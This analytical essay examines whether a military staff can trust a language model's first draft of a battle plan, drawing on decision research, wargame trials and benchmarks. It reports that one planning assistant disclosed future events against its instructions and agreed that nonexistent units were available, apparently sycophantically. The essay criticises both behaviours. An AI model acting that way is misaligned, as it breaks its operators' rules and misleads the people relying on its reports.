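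The best evidence would come from giving models and experienced commanders the same information about situations that are new to both. Judges who don't know which plans are which would score the first plan from each, and skilled opponents would then try to defeat those plans. The researchers would need many drafts from each prompt, since a single draft is one random sample. Viability ratings, such as those from the Air Force experiment near Nellis, provide part of this evidence. Richards and Arrington explain that viability in that experiment meant roughly whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the forces available. A plan can meet those limits and still send a company into an ambush. It would seriously weaken the case for adopting a model's first plan if highly rated drafts kept losing to live opponents, or if the drafts were much worse in unfamiliar situations.

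Finally, he could argue that when time is short any workable plan will do. The draft wouldn't have to be as good as the commander's idea, only worth more now than a better plan would be later. The theory partly supports this. Klein writes that if there is no time for simulation, the decision maker is ready to carry out the action that experience suggests is most likely to succeed. So Klein allows a commander to act on an untested option, but one that comes from her experience.

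Time pressure is only one of four conditions that Klein listed in 1997 as favouring the consideration of a single option. The others are experienced decision makers, changing conditions and ill-defined goals. Comparing options makes more sense when people have to justify the choice, settle a disagreement, find the best answer or handle a lot of computation. A staff may also need to settle for an adequate answer in one part of a plan but not in another. Klein thought that producing an order required speed and an adequate answer. Anticipating the enemy, however, meant looking for the worst thing the enemy might do, and relying on recognition for that could lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception".

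This defence is stronger if delay regularly does more damage than the flaws a quick check would find, and weaker if a few short checks would catch most of the fatal flaws. The officer must also show that time is short. At half past six the battalion has three and a half hours left before its orders are due, and finding out how deep the ford is might take an hour.

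## Is the language model itself an expert whose first option can be trusted?

The operations officer's second possible defence is that the model is itself the expert. In that case, nobody at the river, including the commander, has to recognise anything, and the model's first drafts only have to be sound often enough. With the invented figures from the last section, that means at least 94 times in 100 if nobody tests the draft.

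### Why the claim deserves a hearing

An officer might read a few hundred accounts of river crossings in a career. A large model's training text probably contains many times that number, along with doctrine, engineering manuals and histories of other armies' campaigns. To predict such text well, the model has to learn patterns in it, such as what tends to happen to infantry caught in the water. Recent models also reason at length before they answer, so they can follow a plan through several consequences. As of late 2026, the strongest systems outperform human experts in several fields, including parts of mathematics and programming.

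Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, a regular environment and good feedback, don't require the learner to be human. In 2018 Kahneman said he saw no reason to set limits on what AI can do, and that algorithms should replace humans whenever possible.

Some military evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) gave ten battle scenarios to three models and six officers. They removed names, dates and places so that the models couldn't recall the battle. Each participant assessed the two sides, proposed opening moves, adapted to a surprise such as a supply failure, and explained what decided the outcome. Coders checked each answer against about 30 prepared facts per battle, without knowing which participant had given it. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines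 the share of those facts that an answer stated with the share of its claims that were true.

| Participant | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Best officer, a captain | 0.893 |
| Two colonels, average | 0.879 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.865 |
| Two second lieutenants, average | 0.848 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 |

The best models ranked between the lieutenants and the colonels. These models date from early 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Doumanas and colleagues also judged the best models to be better than the officers at tracing knock-on effects but worse at reading terrain.

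But the score counts facts about a battle, and someone can explain a battle well without being able to plan one. The scenarios came from a company that makes miniatures for wargamers, and some describe battles that never took place, such as a NATO clash with the Warsaw Pact in northern Germany in 1977. The facts in those scenarios must be largely what the game's designers wrote. Every participant also predicted every winner correctly, which suggests that the descriptions made the outcomes fairly easy to guess.

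### What Klein has said about AI

Klein is much less enthusiastic than Kahneman was. QOSHE's *The Difference Between Expertise and Experts* (2025), a repost of one of his essays, describes a "war" on expertise by five communities. He considers the information technology community the most vigorous, because it presents models such as ChatGPT as sufficient for complex tasks. He also discussed AI in a podcast interview, Bounce! Conversations with Larry Weeks' *How to Decide* (2026). Its listed topics include tacit knowledge ("the invisible layer AI can't scrape") and the erosion of expertise when people outsource decisions.

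Tacit knowledge is knowledge people use but can't put into words. The captain in the hot, quiet house couldn't say why he ordered his crew out, so he couldn't have written down the reason for a model to learn from. This is a good objection to using a model as a fire captain, but a weaker one to using it as a planner, because planning staffs work largely from maps and written reports and produce written plans. Klein's interviews have also put a good deal of tacit knowledge into print, where models can learn from it.

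*Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts* also argues that chatbots' knowledge is shallow and inflexible, so they make errors that human experts rarely would, and that they lack the metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking) that lets people notice their mistakes. It acknowledges that chatbots may surpass experts in the future.

Wilcox and Metcalf go further and argue that generative models can't, by design, reason about a situation without precedent. They cite an exercise of 1 July 2025, in which student strategists at the Army War College wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students never mentioned Taiwan, and the output of Donovan, the GPT-4o system they were using, didn't include it either. This is a strange example, because Taiwan comes up often in discussions of China and the model's training text must have been full of it. Leaving out something important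 that the model had every opportunity to learn is a real weakness, and tests of newer models show it too, but it isn't evidence that a model can't reason about unprecedented situations.

### What a model gets feedback on

Training gives a language model an enormous amount of feedback. In the first stage, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program immediately compares the prediction with the token that follows. This feedback is quicker and clearer than any an officer gets, but it measures only how well the model predicts the text. If a history says that a dawn attack failed, training pushes the model towards predicting "failed", whether the attack failed because the plan was bad or because the radios broke.

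A model can still learn a lot about plans this way, as people do from reading military history. But each battle shows only what happened to the plan that was used, so nobody knows how the rejected plan would have turned out. The people who wrote the account also knew the result and often had reputations to protect.

Later stages of training use grades. People, other models or checking programs score the model's answers, and the training raises the probability of answers like those that scored well. This method, reinforcement learning, works best when a program can tell right from wrong, as it can with arithmetic and much computer code. Only some of the ford plan is like that:

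| Planning task | Can anyone check the answer reliably? |
|---|---|
| Marching times | Yes, from distance and speed |
| Fuel and ammunition | Mostly, if the consumption rates are right |
| What the defenders can see from the far bank | Largely, with accurate terrain data |
| Whether the ford is passable tonight | Only with a fresh measurement |
| What the enemy commander will do | Seldom, and even afterwards his reasons may be unclear |

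A language model is likely to have the uneven expertise that Kahneman and Klein expect of people. Training can repeatedly correct its errors in calculating march times because the right answers are known. For example, a company that covers three kilometres an hour in the dark needs three hours to reach a ford nine kilometres away. There is no comparable set of correct answers for whether the enemy commander will move a platoon to the ford when he hears firing at the bridge. The model may therefore be excellent at movement tables while its account of the enemy's intentions, written in the same confident prose, is little better than a guess.

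### Can simulated battles fill the gap?

A simulator could provide practice that real wars don't. In 2024, Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a reinforcement-learning program that had practised on 112,000 simulated battles, far more than any officer could fight.

The scenario happens to resemble the one at the river. In a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, a task force had to cross a river over one or more of four bridges, destroy the defenders and seize an objective on the far side. COA-GPT used two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and a version of it that could also read images. They received the mission, the terrain, every unit's position and some extracts from doctrine, and gave each unit one order at the start. The task force earned ten points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and each enemy it destroyed, and lost ten for each of its units that was destroyed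 or retreated over a bridge.

Working from text alone and without human help, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the program that had practiced. This counts against a strict reading of the second condition, since general knowledge from text beat extensive practice in the same scenario. But even the best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent below a human expert, and its plans lost more friendly units. The comparison was a little unfair to the model, because the expert could steer his units throughout the battle, but the versions with human feedback had a good deal of help. In the second round, the person gave the model a large part of the plan, telling it to send only the scout to one bridge and to split most of the remaining units into two groups heading for the enemy artillery.

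The enemy was also very simple. Its ground units took up fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. A plan that beats this enemy may fail against an enemy that blows up the bridge.

The Air Force wants much more realistic opponents in its wargames. Losey reports that it has asked industry for games in which AI agents represent "every entity" and play against people or each other. But the Air Force's Niewood said the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", although he thought AI personas of commanders might help. China is particularly hard to simulate because it hasn't recently fought a major regional war that American analysts could watch. If a simulator's designers guess wrongly how a Chinese commander reacts to a crossing, a model could train on a million simulated crossings and become very good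 at beating an opponent who doesn't act like the real one.

### Why the first draft has no special claim

Take-the-first works for chess masters because their better moves tend to come earlier. A model's separate drafts have no such order. If the operations officer enters the same prompt in two fresh sessions, both drafts come from the same probability distribution, and the second session has no access to the first. The better draft is therefore equally likely to be either one. In terms of the earlier two-scheme example, p is only 0.5. For n drafts, ignoring ties,

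P(the first draft is the best) = 1/n

A master's first idea is usually better than her third, but a model's first draft is on average exactly as good as its third.

Doumanas and colleagues ran each model five times on every scenario and scored only the fifth run. They say in one place that the fifth run consistently had the most complete and coherent reasoning, and in another that they chose it in advance because earlier tests had suggested that reasoning stabilizes after the first few runs. But every run started in a fresh session without memory, so the earlier runs couldn't have improved the fifth. It was an ordinary draw if they chose it in advance, but if they chose it for its quality, the models' scores are too high.

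Turning off the randomness doesn't turn the first draft into the best one, because the software picks tokens by probability, and a probable plan needn't be a good plan. Suppose a model would write the bridge rush half the time, the ford plan 30 percent of the time and a boat crossing 20 percent of the time, and that these plans are worth 3, 8 and 5 points. The average draft is worth

0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.9

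If the software always chose the most likely plan, the staff would always get the bridge rush, which is worth 3. Good training can change this. If it raised the probability of the ford plan to 80 percent and left the others at 10 percent each, the average draft would be worth 7.2, and the most likely plan would also be the best. A plan's likelihood therefore matches its quality to the extent that training rewarded good plans, which raises the problem of feedback again.

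In practice, a language model's drafts vary. Goecks and Waytowich had each version of COA-GPT write five courses of action (COAs) and ran each one ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so they attribute the spread in scores to differences between the COAs. Human feedback raised the average score and narrowed the spread. Shrivastava and others, cited by Doumanas and colleagues, found that five models gave significantly inconsistent answers in open-ended wargames under identical conditions.

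Why not generate several drafts, then? Suppose each is sound 80 percent of the time. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one of three is sound is

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 percent

But the three drafts share a prompt. Suppose a wrong fact in the prompt ruins every draft in 15 percent of cases, and the remaining failures are independent. A single draft is still sound 80 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of the three is sound rises only to about 85 percent, and someone also has to pick the sound one.

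Asking for three COAs in a single answer is different, because the first COA is part of the model's input when it writes the second. The first might then be better than the others. COA-GPT's instructions, for instance, require each COA to differ significantly from the rest, so later ones could resemble the major's filler options, which exist mainly to be different. Evaluators could test this by scoring the COAs without knowing their order, then comparing the scores by position.

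A model's first draft may still be good. If the model's average draft is good enough, so is its first one, on average. The operations officer needs to know how often the model's drafts are sound.

### How trials have judged machine plans

The highest figure comes from the Air Force's 2025 experiment near Nellis, the third in the DASH series. Henley reports that 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those written by people. If "viable" meant "sound", the tool would exceed the 94 percent threshold, and the staff could start writing orders.

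But a viable plan only had to fit limits such as fuel, and a sound one must also survive the enemy. To reach 94 percent overall, the share of viable plans that survive would have to be

0.94 / 0.97 ≈ 97 percent

and the viability score doesn't measure that share.

The human score came from operators whom the organisers had deliberately taken outside their normal training, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). They had an hour for problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and about 20 pages of background beforehand. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. In experience, the operators were closer to the small-town crews at the burning oil tank than to Klein's commanders. The 97 percent was also the score of the best of several tools,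 the one with the specially prepared data. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the series, said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Still, the operations officer can fairly reply that his own staff may be inexperienced too. If the alternative to the model is a tired captain planning his first river crossing, the right comparison is with people working outside their expertise, and the model did much better than they did.

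The tools in the previous experiment, in the summer of 2025, did less well. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude says an algorithm produced ten COAs in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But the machine's COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example of an error was matching an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. The third experiment was a poor test of whether the tools still made this kind of error because, as Henley explains, the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, announcing closed airfields or delays.

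Breaking Defense reports that in the first experiment, people produced three times as many valid solutions when they worked with the tools, and that machine errors were "on par with human error". *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later two-week event in which a Space Force officer led the crew. The findings it reports are about workload and how well the two services worked together, so they don't help much in judging a plan.

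*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a study, conducted with the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, of an assistant built by the simulation company CAE. OpenAI's o1 wrote an overall plan for guarding a sensitive site, o1-mini turned it into next steps as events unfolded, and GPT-4o answered questions. Ten CAE employees without military experience directed a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle against various threats.

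The assistant's advice didn't help the participants. In the quiet version of the scenario, they resolved 76 percent of threats with the assistant and 80 percent without it. In the busy version, they resolved 41.4 percent with it and 42.1 percent without it. Neither difference was significant. Participants could ignore the assistant, and the task was simple, so these results are a weak measure of the quality of its plans. The research team read the logs and found most of the suggestions credible, but it didn't assess their accuracy objectively.

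The assistant also made basic mistakes despite having an unrealistic advantage. The program gave o1 the list of coming threats at the start, and the assistant sometimes told users about events before they happened, although its instructions forbade this. It invented a main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. When a user asked whether more armed units were available, it said yes, although its prompt listed only one. The models date from 2024 and current ones are much stronger, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of error to look for than to how often they occur now.

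*Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the lieutenant colonel's situation. Schroder and colleagues adapted Palantir's AIP platform to write COAs for a battalion, trained a model further on manuals and military documents, and tested it on tactical scenarios that senior military professionals had written. It showed potential to produce effective plans for specific scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs and couldn't work properly with visual graphics. The problem with graphics is a serious handicap because much of a battalion's plan is on a map. They recommend caution in using commercial tools for the MDMP.

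### What current models leave out

Most of these trials used models that are now at least one generation old. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the team work at Scale AI, which sells planning agents, so the team had no obvious reason to make models look bad.

The study tested language models on mission analysis, the step before anyone writes a course of action. Each model received ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis, some of them incomplete or contradictory, and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Experts had listed 1,257 items across ten scenarios, covering what a good brief should contain and which mistakes it should avoid. Another model graded the briefs against these lists. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right.

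Results varied greatly with the kind of item. The categories below overlap, because the researchers sorted items both by topic and by how much reasoning they required:

| What the brief had to contain | Share of items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the force may or must do | 72% |
| Points stated in one document | 58% |
| Conclusions drawn from several documents | 49% |
| Decisions the commander will face, and where to watch for signs | 38% |
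| Judgements that no document states | 33% |
| Information the commander needs before deciding | 31% |

In one scenario, American forces are protecting Cuban civilians while the staff also prepares plans for regime change, which the President hasn't authorised. A good brief should point out that the two must be kept separate and be seen as separate. In the river example, a similar judgement might be that the commander has to know the depth of the ford by midnight, because after that the company can't get back in time to try anything else. The documents would give the distances and the hour of dawn, but someone would have to work out the deadline from them.

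About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. Only 1.6 percent were statements the grading model classified as incorrect or unsupported, though it did not clearly classify more than a quarter of the failures. Someone who reads a draft to see whether it sounds right may miss an omission, because there is no wrong sentence to notice. Each brief also contained three to five of the listed mistakes, such as treating an uncertain attribution as confirmed, and about two of these were critical.

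These scores don't necessarily mean that the models are worse than people. The benchmark includes no briefs by human staffs, and a battalion's planners might score well under 62 percent. The word limit also lowered the models' scores somewhat. With about 126 items per scenario, a brief covering everything would have had only 24 words for each. When the researchers removed the limit, longer briefs tended to score higher, though the models' ranking hardly changed. The researchers also set reasoning effort to medium where they could, so some models could probably have done better.

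Even so, as the feedback problem would lead us to expect, current models are good at carrying forward what the documents say and much weaker at anticipating the decisions that the situation will force. A course of action depends on anticipating those decisions. A model that is very good at fuel tables but gets only a third of the unstated judgements right isn't yet the kind of expert the operations officer needs, even if it plans better than some of his colleagues.

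A content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence and without explanation in every brief for one scenario and in four of five for another. On the other briefs, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5. A staff that has dropped its own planning in favour of one model would need a fallback for when its output is cut off.

### Can a model find the faults in its own plan?

If a model could reliably catch its own bad drafts, the staff could leave the testing to it. Reasoning models already do some of this checking as they write. *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts* questions whether chatbots can detect their own errors, but its argument is based on how they process information, so it doesn't establish how many faults a current model would find in a course of action.

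GPT-5.6 graded the briefs in MA-Bench, and two versions of GPT-5.6 were also among the models that wrote them. On a sample of 190 verdicts, the grader's agreement with the majority of four expert planners was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' average agreement with one another was 0.43. So a model can find faults in planning documents about as well as a qualified planner when it has a list of what should be there.

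When writing briefs, the same family of models still left out many things that a grader with the list would notice. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't ask models to review their own briefs, which would probably catch some of the omissions. But a model that doesn't think of the midnight deadline while writing may also miss it while checking.

A language model can also agree with whatever a leading question suggests, as the assistant did when it agreed there were more armed units. An officer who asks whether the ford plan is all right may get a yes for the same reason. Price and colleagues recommend checking such outputs against the scenario's rules, doctrine and physical constraints such as where the units are. An ordinary program could do part of this, for instance by rejecting a plan that uses more trucks than the battalion owns.

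To check the rest, a model would need a list like the experts', written for this river and this enemy. Writing that list is most of mission analysis, so the staff would still have to do that work before it could trust the check.

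## Can a commander judge a plan that someone else thought of?

If the model isn't expert enough for a staff to adopt its draft untested, the lieutenant colonel is the obvious person to test it. She may, as the operations officer can argue, recognise a good plan that she would never have thought of herself, but his defence also requires her to notice a bad one. The earlier formula represents this ability as s, the chance that testing catches an unsound plan. It might be lower when she is given a finished plan than when she has worked one out from the situation. The closest experiments on this used airline pilots and chess players.

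### Forward and backward reasoning

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, argue that a computer that recommends a finished decision pushes people to reason backward. A person reasoning backward starts from the option offered and checks whether the situation supports it, instead of starting from the situation and working towards an option, which is forward reasoning.

Klein's commanders mostly reasoned from the situation to a plan. The rescue lieutenant on the overpass had seen that the woman was lying face down before he thought of the harness, so when he imagined using it, he already knew the fact that ruled it out.

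Suppose the lieutenant colonel starts instead from a draft that sends a company across the ford at three in the morning. She asks how deep the water is, how long the march will take and whether one company is enough. These are good questions, but they all come from what is in the draft. If the neighbouring battalion is going to move its trucks along the same track at two, nothing in the draft will prompt her to ask about it. She would be more likely to find out if she had checked what was due to move through the area that night before she had a route in mind.

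Backward reasoning can be careful, as when an engineer checks a colleague's bridge design and catches errors. The danger is that the proposed option determines what the checker looks at.

### Thirty-two pilots and a full airport

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, who had a median of 2,500 flying hours. The pilots had to choose a diversion, which is a landing at an airport other than the planned one. Each pilot sat alone in a flight simulator and thought aloud through three emergencies. A tablet listed the surrounding airports, with the weather and runways at each and the fuel the aircraft would have left on arrival.

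In one of them, a flight from Egypt was about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closed the airport. The tablet's top recommendation was Hanover, Hamburg's usual alternate, which had good weather and good ground connections. But every other aircraft bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and Hanover was filling up, as it had in the real incident behind the scenario. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula that did not include traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool used only the information in the table.

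Experienced pilots know about this problem. When the researchers discussed the scenario beforehand with four other pilots, those pilots brought up the traffic at Hanover without prompting. In the experiment, the chance that a pilot would think of it depended on the version of the tablet:

| Version | What the pilot saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The list of airports, once the emergency began | 1 of 8 |
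| Recommendations | The same list, with up to three airports recommended | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | The list throughout the flight, with possible problems highlighted | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Highlights throughout, and recommendations in the emergency | 3 of 8 |

The difference between the baseline and recommendation conditions is statistically significant (p = .02), even with so few pilots. All eight pilots who received recommendations also looked for options of their own. None of the five who considered the recommended airports as well thought of the traffic, but two of the three who ignored the recommendations did. Those three may have been more careful pilots, but we would expect this pattern if the recommendations had narrowed the other pilots' view of the situation.

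Half the pilots with continuous support made the same mistake, although their tablets gave no recommendations. The highlights seem to have influenced some of them. Berlin's runways were slightly wet, which the pilots considered harmless, but the tablet marked this in red and several found the red hard to ignore. Pilots with the baseline version mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all.

The study is weaker evidence for a remedy. Three of the eight pilots with both kinds of help overlooked the traffic, compared with six of the eight who had only recommendations. Zhang and colleagues tested each version only against the baseline. Applying their test to these two groups gives p ≈ .16, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

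People can also agree with a machine without deferring to it. In another scenario, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The tablet favoured Casablanca, and the researchers expected pilots to resist because the discussion group had preferred to stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the baseline version, which gave neither recommendations nor highlights. With a passenger having a heart attack, the deciding factor was that Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than the alternative.

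### Did the recommendations save time?

The operations officer wants the machine draft mainly because it is quick. The pilots' decision times suggest that reading and checking a recommendation can use up much of the time it saves.

When an engine failed shortly after take-off, pilots with recommendations decided an average of 85 seconds sooner than pilots with the baseline version, though this difference was just short of significance (p = .066). Pilots with continuous support decided 99 seconds sooner than baseline, and pilots with the combination 119 seconds sooner. In the heart attack scenario, pilots with the combination decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots with only recommendations (p = .073), who were no quicker than the baseline group. At Hamburg, where there was no time pressure, the version made no significant difference.

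Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the pilots' preparation before the emergency. Many pilots with the combination had used the continuous display to pick Casablanca in advance as their destination if something urgent happened. When the tablet recommended Casablanca, it confirmed a plan they already had. Pilots who had only the recommendation were less prepared, so they had to check it from scratch.

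A lieutenant colonel who has spent half an hour studying the map could probably judge the ford plan faster than one who reads the draft first. Reading the draft first may therefore save less time than it seems to, unless the commander skips checking the plan.

A battalion staff has several people and hours to work, whereas each of these pilots had minutes and worked without the usual colleague in the next seat. A current language model might also have accounted for the traffic at Hanover, which a scoring formula couldn't do. But the most common failure in the mission-analysis benchmark was also omission, the kind of error these pilots failed to notice.

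### Drawing a route and approving one

An older set of experiments shows in more detail how a ready-made plan changes what an expert looks at. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to re-plan flights around bad weather. Ten drew their own routes on a map, one leg at a time, while a computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route that kept within limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools and saw a route suggested by the computer at the start.

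In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the path of a flight from Portland to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it suggested. Only two of the ten who drew their own chose that route, and six stayed farther from the storm.

The pilots who drew their routes had to decide at one point whether to turn towards their destination or continue north for another leg. They zoomed in to choose, and saw that the direct leg passed close to the storm's forecast position. That made them consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the suggested route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed to clear the storm comfortably. Nearly every pilot in all three groups had looked at the weather radar. They had much the same information, but those drawing a route looked at it to choose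 the next leg.

Layton and colleagues therefore think it explains little to say that the pilots relied too much on the computer. They also admit making the same oversight. They had predicted in general terms that a suggestion might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but hadn't realised this would matter in their own first case.

One of the pilots who could ask for a route looked at the radar, decided to go north and only then asked the computer. He accepted its route because it looked like "about what I would have in mind". He had reasoned forward about the direction but not about the details. The same could happen if the lieutenant colonel chose the ford herself and had the model write the rest of the plan. She might have good reasons for crossing upstream and still miss that the draft leaves the company on an exposed bank for twenty minutes.

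The computer's northern route was reasonable, though, and in the second case its suggestions helped. A storm blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, and pilots could go around it to the north, with tailwinds, or to the south, with headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three of the ten had never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots with access to the computer's suggestions, 19 went north. People who reason forward can miss facts too, and a computer is good at catching the kind used in calculations.

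For the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers had the computer give bad advice. Its program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it suggested flying between two severe thunderstorms that might well merge. Pilots know how unpredictable Texas summer storms are, so they had the knowledge to reject this route.

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports on the 30 pilots together with 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. A computer suggestion made early in a person's own thinking affected how they assessed the situation and judged the possible routes. If the suggestion was poor, it could strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

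The effect on how people assessed the situation weakens the operations officer's defence more than any other result. In Klein's model, the commander uses her assessment of the situation to see that an option won't work. If the draft also influences that assessment, she is testing the plan against an assessment that the plan helped to form. The dispatchers are also fairly similar to a planning staff, since they sit at desks and use displays and reports to make plans that someone else carries out.

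### Playing on from someone else's move

After the commander approves the ford plan, she'll probably have to change it during the night. Similarly, chess players who receive a move from a computer still have to play the rest of the game.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment by Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani with about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. The players played full games. In some games, the computer showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical. In the rest, they had no help.

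Players who saw the best move did better on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. One said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." A warning that didn't name a move improved the immediate decision less, but players who got one also did better on later moves. Expert players got more than 70 percent of the benefit of seeing the move from the warning alone, while weaker players got less. Players did better with either kind of help than with none.

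Play got worse after a good move, perhaps because the players stopped thinking, as the one who got lazy did. Or the move may have taken them into a position they didn't know how to play, which would explain why they needed longer.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, provide evidence for the second explanation. A chess engine's best move is best if the player continues perfectly. People don't, so the researchers looked for the move that would give a particular player the best result if he then went on playing in his usual way. They write the value of a move a in position s as

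Q_H(s, a) = E[r + V_H(s′)]

Here r is any immediate reward, s′ is the next position, V_H(s′) is the result that a human of that strength can expect from there, and E is the average over what might happen. An engine does the same calculation but replaces V_H with the value of perfect play. The two calculations can give different moves, because a position that is winning for a machine may be very hard for a club player to handle.

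A neural network trained on 256 million positions from online games estimated V_H. Twenty players then played 600 games in total, each starting just after a move that the player had usually not chosen. That move was either the engine's best move, the move that suited players of that strength, or the move a human had played. Players rated below 2,000 did significantly better after the move that suited them than after the engine's, by more than 35 percentage points at the lowest ratings. Among the strongest players there was no difference.

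These players could not be lazy about the suggested move, since it was already on the board. The position alone was enough to hurt the weaker players. But the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary games, because the researchers picked positions where they expected the choice of move to matter a great deal. In simulations using random positions, the advantage was a little over 2 percent for players rated 800 and about 0.3 percent for those rated 2,400.

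A staff could apply the same reasoning to a plan. Suppose the machine's ford plan is worth 9 points if the night goes as written, but only 2 if the staff has to change it, because nobody understands it well enough to change it sensibly. The lieutenant colonel's own plan is worth 7 as written and 5 after changes. If c is the chance that the plan has to change,

value of the machine's plan = 9(1 − c) + 2c = 9 − 7c

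value of her own plan = 7(1 − c) + 5c = 7 − 2c

The machine's plan is better only if c is below 0.4. The numbers are invented, but they show how a staff could be right that the draft is the better plan as written and still do worse by adopting it. Against an enemy who is trying to upset the plan, c may be high.

The chess results offer the operations officer some reassurance. The strongest players coped with the engine's moves as well as with moves chosen to suit them, so a very capable commander might adapt a plan she didn't devise. Players who saw the best move also did better overall than players without help, despite the mistakes that followed. But the advice in these experiments came from engines that play far better than any human, and the evidence on machine drafts doesn't support that much confidence in a language model's plan.

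The success of the warnings suggests that a model could help without writing a plan, for example by flagging the depth of the ford as the critical question for the lieutenant colonel. This would leave the thinking to her. But the model would have to identify which questions are critical, as a chess engine can. This was one of the models' weakest points in the mission-analysis benchmark, so their warnings would probably miss many of those questions.

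### Players who ignored good advice

So far the evidence favours forming a view before looking at the machine's. But people who do this may then refuse to give up their view when the machine's advice is better.

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024), in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, studied 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon. The players judged who stood better in 20 positions, and by how much, choosing from four answers. They then saw another person's answers and could revise their own. This adviser was either an International Master who got 75 percent of the positions right or a casual player who got 15 percent right, which is worse than guessing. Some players knew which adviser they had, and others knew only that it could be either.

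| | Stronger half of players | Weaker half of players |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 41.8% | 31.2% |
| Correct after the master's advice | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Kept their own answer when they disagreed with a known master | 52.5% | 46.8% |

Even when the players knew that the advice came from a master, they stuck to their own answer about half the time they disagreed with him. Bouacida and colleagues estimate that simply following whoever was more likely to be right would have added another 22 percentage points for the stronger players and 30 for the weaker ones.

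This weakens the case for always trusting the human. If a model plans better than a tired captain, the battalion could lose a good plan when the captain insists on his own. The earlier formula, (1 − p)(1 − s), doesn't account for that loss.

But another result from the same experiment weakens the operations officer's defence, which assumes that a commander can tell a good plan from a bad one. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they didn't know who the adviser was.

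The task was hard in some ways. The players saw only the adviser's verdict, without reasons, and had four minutes to reconsider ten positions, or 24 seconds for each. Those with ratings averaged 1,490, well below the masters whose first moves deserved trust in the earlier experiments. An experienced commander needs to do better than these players did, and she should if she has an hour with a full written plan.

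The pilots accepted a bad recommendation too easily, while the chess players rejected good advice too often. The pilots saw the recommendation before they had settled on an answer, whereas the chess players had already written theirs down. That may explain the contrast, though the tasks and advisers also differed. A commander who is asked to think before seeing the draft may therefore accept fewer unsound drafts but reject more sound ones. At the river that is probably a good exchange, because the staff would lose some planning time by rejecting a sound draft but could lose a company by accepting an unsound one.

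### Judging a draft in a headquarters

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes an experiment that, unlike those with pilots and chess players, used a language model. People chose investment funds to suit a given investor, with help from an AI assistant. One version of the assistant recommended a set of funds with short explanations. The other first asked people to describe their own plan and reasons, then commented on what they had written, pointing out things they might have missed.

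People who wrote a plan first ended up with slightly better diversified investments and made fewer trades. They also found the comments easier to understand, because the comments were about their own ideas. But opinion was evenly divided between this version and direct recommendations, which people thought gave them more fresh ideas. Fresh ideas are an advantage for a staff whose commander has thought only of the bridge.

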